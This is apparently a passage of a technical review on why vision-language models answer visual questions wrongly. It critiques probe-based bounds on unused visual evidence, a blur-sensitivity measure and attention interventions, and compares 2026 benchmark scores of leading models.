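Let q be the share of evidence-free errors in which the probe finds nothing. Evidence-free errors make up 1 − μ of all errors, so the share of errors with no detection, P(M = 0), must be at least q(1 − μ). Rearranging gives the lower bound, μ ≥ 1 − P(M = 0)/q. Nobody can measure q, because nobody knows which errors are evidence-free, so Veikherman and colleagues assume that it is at least as high as the non-detection rate after degrading. For the upper bound, they assume that the probe detects evidence that is present at least as often as it does after emphasising.

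| | LLaVA-1.6 7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with detected evidence (the estimate) | 84.4% | 70.0% |
| Errors without detected evidence | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| Lower bound | 77.5% | 61.0% |
| Non-detection after degrading, implied by the bound | 69% | 77% |

The last row can be calculated from the others. For LLaVA, 15.6% divided by the unknown rate must equal 100% − 77.5% = 22.5%, so the rate is about 69%. This fits the results for other noise levels, where non-detection rises from 13.5% without noise to 89.6% at 90% noise. However, 13.5% non-detection without noise means detection in 86.5% of errors, which should match the estimate of 84.4%. The paper does not explain the difference. Dividing 84.4% by the 88.8% detected after emphasising gives an upper bound of about 95%.

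### How the bound depends on false alarms

A non-detection rate of 69% assumes that the probe gives a false alarm in at most 31% of LLaVA's evidence-free errors, and for Qwen the limit is 23%. Noisy images may give a poor estimate of these rates. The probe was trained on clean images, so it may miss a colour that the states in a noisy region still contain, because those states differ from those in its training data. Noise also hides what the object is. In a clean image, the visual tokens may identify a banana without preserving its colour, and the lens could still rank "yellow" highly because the two words often appear together in text. Both effects would make the lower bound too high.

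The same formula shows how much the result depends on the false-alarm rate:

| False alarms in evidence-free errors | Minimum share with unused evidence, LLaVA | Minimum share, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 67% |
| 30% | 78% | 57% |
| 50% | 69% | 40% |
| 70% | 48% | 0% |

The conclusion that most errors leave the evidence unused is therefore fairly robust for LLaVA, where it holds for any false-alarm rate up to 69%, but less so for Qwen, where the limit is 40%.

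The probe's accuracy on labelled attributes suggests lower rates than these. On development data for LLaVA, the attribute probe was 89% accurate for colour, 91% for material and 81% for shape. But these tests used attributes annotators had marked as absent, many of which are probably easy to reject, such as "purple" for a banana. Models' wrong answers are likely to be closer to the correct ones.

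### Evidence for the right answer and for the wrong one

The probe also has an advantage over the model because it receives the object's location. It only has to check one proposed answer, which in this analysis is always the correct one, while the model has to choose from up to 15 options.

The procedure doesn't require the evidence for the right answer to be stronger than the evidence for the model's answer. Suppose a car is grey, the model says "white", and the lens ranks the forms of "white" first and those of "grey" second at every token. "Grey" then outranks nine of the ten other colours and scores 0.9, while "white" scores 1.0. A score of 0.9 may be enough for a detection, in which case the error would count as a failure to use the evidence for grey, even though the model's answer was the one the visual tokens favoured.

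Veikherman and colleagues do not report how often the probe detects evidence for the model's own wrong answer. The middle-layer hit rates for yes/no questions lack a similar comparison. A direct test would compare the probe's scores for the right answer and the model's answer in each error. If the right answer scored higher in about half of the errors, the detections would do little to explain why the model erred. A share of 80% or 90% would make the case for unused evidence much stronger.

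Some errors may also be disagreements about words. Veikherman and colleagues merged the dataset's labels to get short lists of options, so an off-white object counts as "grey", a beige one as "white" and an octagonal one as "triangular". A model that calls a stop sign "round" would be marked wrong. The probe learned from the merged labels and could adapt to them, but the model never saw them.

Even correctly detected evidence may not have been usable. In Qwen, the ranks for colour improve sharply only near the last layers, when the answer position has few layers left in which to collect the information. The visual tokens must have contained the colour earlier, but perhaps in a form that the rest of the model could not use.

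### Directing attention to the object

Veikherman and colleagues then tested whether the errors with detected evidence are easier to correct. They multiplied the attention from text tokens to the object's region by about 7.4, relative to other positions, in every layer and head. This corrected 25.2% of the errors with detected evidence and 12% of the others.

The difference supports the claim that the probe picks up something relevant to the model's answers, but it is less clear that this is unused evidence. Large, sharp objects are easier for the probe and may also benefit more from extra attention, so the comparison should be repeated among objects of similar size. Attention also cannot retrieve evidence that does not exist, so the 12% implies that either the probe missed evidence in some of these errors or the intervention corrected some answers by luck. If luck explains all of the 12%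 and is equally common in both groups, better use of evidence accounts for only about 13 of the 25 points.

The intervention showed the model where to look, but three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained, and 4.7% of correct answers became wrong. If the same rates held for LLaVA alone, about 9 in every 100 questions would change from wrong to right and 3 from right to wrong, a net gain of 6 percentage points. Failure to locate the object therefore seems to explain some errors but not most.

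### Blurring the relevant region

Another way to look for unused evidence is to remove it and see whether the answer changes. Genpei Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, located the part of the image that each question concerns, blurred it and compared the model's probabilities for the next token before and after. The measure is

VSI = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / p_blurred(w)]

where the sum runs over all tokens w in the vocabulary. It is 0 if the blur changes nothing. Zhang calls a model insensitive on a question if the value is below 0.05. This allows for some reaction. With natural logarithms, a fall in the probability of "yes" from 90% to 80% gives 0.037 and still counts as insensitive.

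Across six open models and three benchmarks, including POPE and MMVP, the insensitive share ranged from 40% to 97%. The models still made some use of the pictures. In a test of Qwen3-VL-8B on 200 questions, the share was 41.5% when the blur covered only the relevant region and 6% when it covered the whole image.

Genpei Zhang tested whether the encoders register the blur, using 83 questions on which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive. Zhang trained linear probes on each model's encoder to tell blurred images from clean ones. The probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, but the models' top answer token changed on only 2% to 11% of the questions. Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a gap of 66 to 71 percentage points between encoder and output.

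This gap is much less informative than it looks. A probe that guessed at random would be right half the time and still produce a gap of 39 to 48 points. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the low rate of changed answers also follows almost directly from how Zhang selected the questions. Most importantly, the probe detects the blur, not the right answer. A model should often give the same answer to both images, because a blurred dog may still be recognisable, and the answer to a question about an absent object stays "no" whatever the blur covers.

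Insensitivity is often harmless, since even Qwen3-VL-8B's least sensitive answers were mostly correct on both POPE and MMVP. On POPE, the model was wrong on 10.5% of the fifth of questions with the lowest VSI and on none of the fifth with the highest. On MMVP, the order reversed, with 15% wrong in the lowest fifth and 25% in the highest.

Zhang also found that models tend to be insensitive on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 between models, and attributes this to their encoders' similar training. But all the models received the same blurred images, which could also explain the correlation. If the blur missed the relevant region or left the answer obvious, it would have little effect on any of them.

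### Leading models in 2026

The open models in these studies are weaker than the leading commercial ones, so their errors might no longer be typical. Three older tests of basic vision allow a comparison over time. BLINK turns classic computer-vision tasks into questions. When Fu, Hu and colleagues introduced it in 2024, GPT-4V scored 51.26%, compared with about 38% for guessing. Four models averaged 58% that year on BlindTest, a set of simple drawings. Five models averaged 17% on Vo and colleagues' set of altered images, such as animals with an extra leg. The results below come from ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0* page, which compares the company's model with three competitors.

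| Model | BLINK | BlindTest | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed2.0 Pro | 79.5% | 98.6% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 97.5% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.3% | 84.2% | 28.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.1% | 77.2% | 21.4% |

Two of the four models have nearly solved BlindTest, so line crossings and touching circles are no longer a general weakness. The altered images remain hard for most of them, but Seed2.0 Pro scores 77.4%, so current methods can handle many of these conflicts. Newer models have since replaced all four. BabyVision tests early visual skills such as tracking and telling similar patterns apart. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.1* reports that GPT-5.5 scores 55.9% on it, up from 37.4% for GPT-5.2, and that Seed2.1 Pro scores 73.7%, up from 60.6% for its predecessor.

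Progress is less even on images that conflict with familiar counts. Of the 16 models Alzahrani and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 5 did best on ordinary images, with 96.9% correct, but it got only 47.5% of the altered images right. Gemma-4-31B, a much smaller open model, got 64.6% of the altered images right. Letting models reason before answering raised accuracy by an average of 3.8 percentage points in the four open models tested.

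In the latest benchmarks, leading models still get many questions wrong that people find easy. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions that three people all answered correctly. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6%, with a question counted as solved if any of three tries was correct. It scored 83.4% on telling fine details apart but only 27.5% on counting, which was still the highest counting score of the eight. The benchmark excludes questions that models already answered reliably, so these scores exaggerate how often models fail at everyday visual questions.

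Other tests from 2026 had similar results. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) lists scores for PerceptionBench, which tests visual skills separately. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.4% on counting, 62.1% on attributes and 55.5% on depth, while Claude Fable 5 scored 52.9%, 60.9% and 51.5%. The hardest of the tests is ActiveVision, which has 85 questions, including some on counting enclosed areas and connected shapes. According to *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), people averaged 96.1%, GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. GPT-5.5 scored 2.4% without the images, so having them helped it answer only seven more questions correctly.

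### What answers alone can reveal

None of these scores shows whether the evidence was missing or unused. Su and colleagues say that failures on their benchmark do not establish what caused them. For closed models, outsiders can see only the answers and, in some cases, their probabilities.

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on a detail in an image by removing that detail. If the answer should change but does not, the detail had no influence on it. This result does not show whether the encoder failed to register the detail or the language model failed to use it. The type of error does not show this either, because a model may give the expected answer in both cases.

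Asking two questions about the same image is more informative, because the visual tokens are identical for both when the image comes before the question. Suppose a model fails when asked for the colour of a traffic light, but reliably says whether the light is red across pairs of images that differ only in that colour. The visual tokens must then contain the colour, and the first error is a failure to use it.

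This reasoning assumes that the model encodes the image without access to the question, which outsiders can't verify for a closed system. It also can't show that the evidence is missing, because a model that fails on every version of the question may have encoded the evidence but be unable to use it for any of them.
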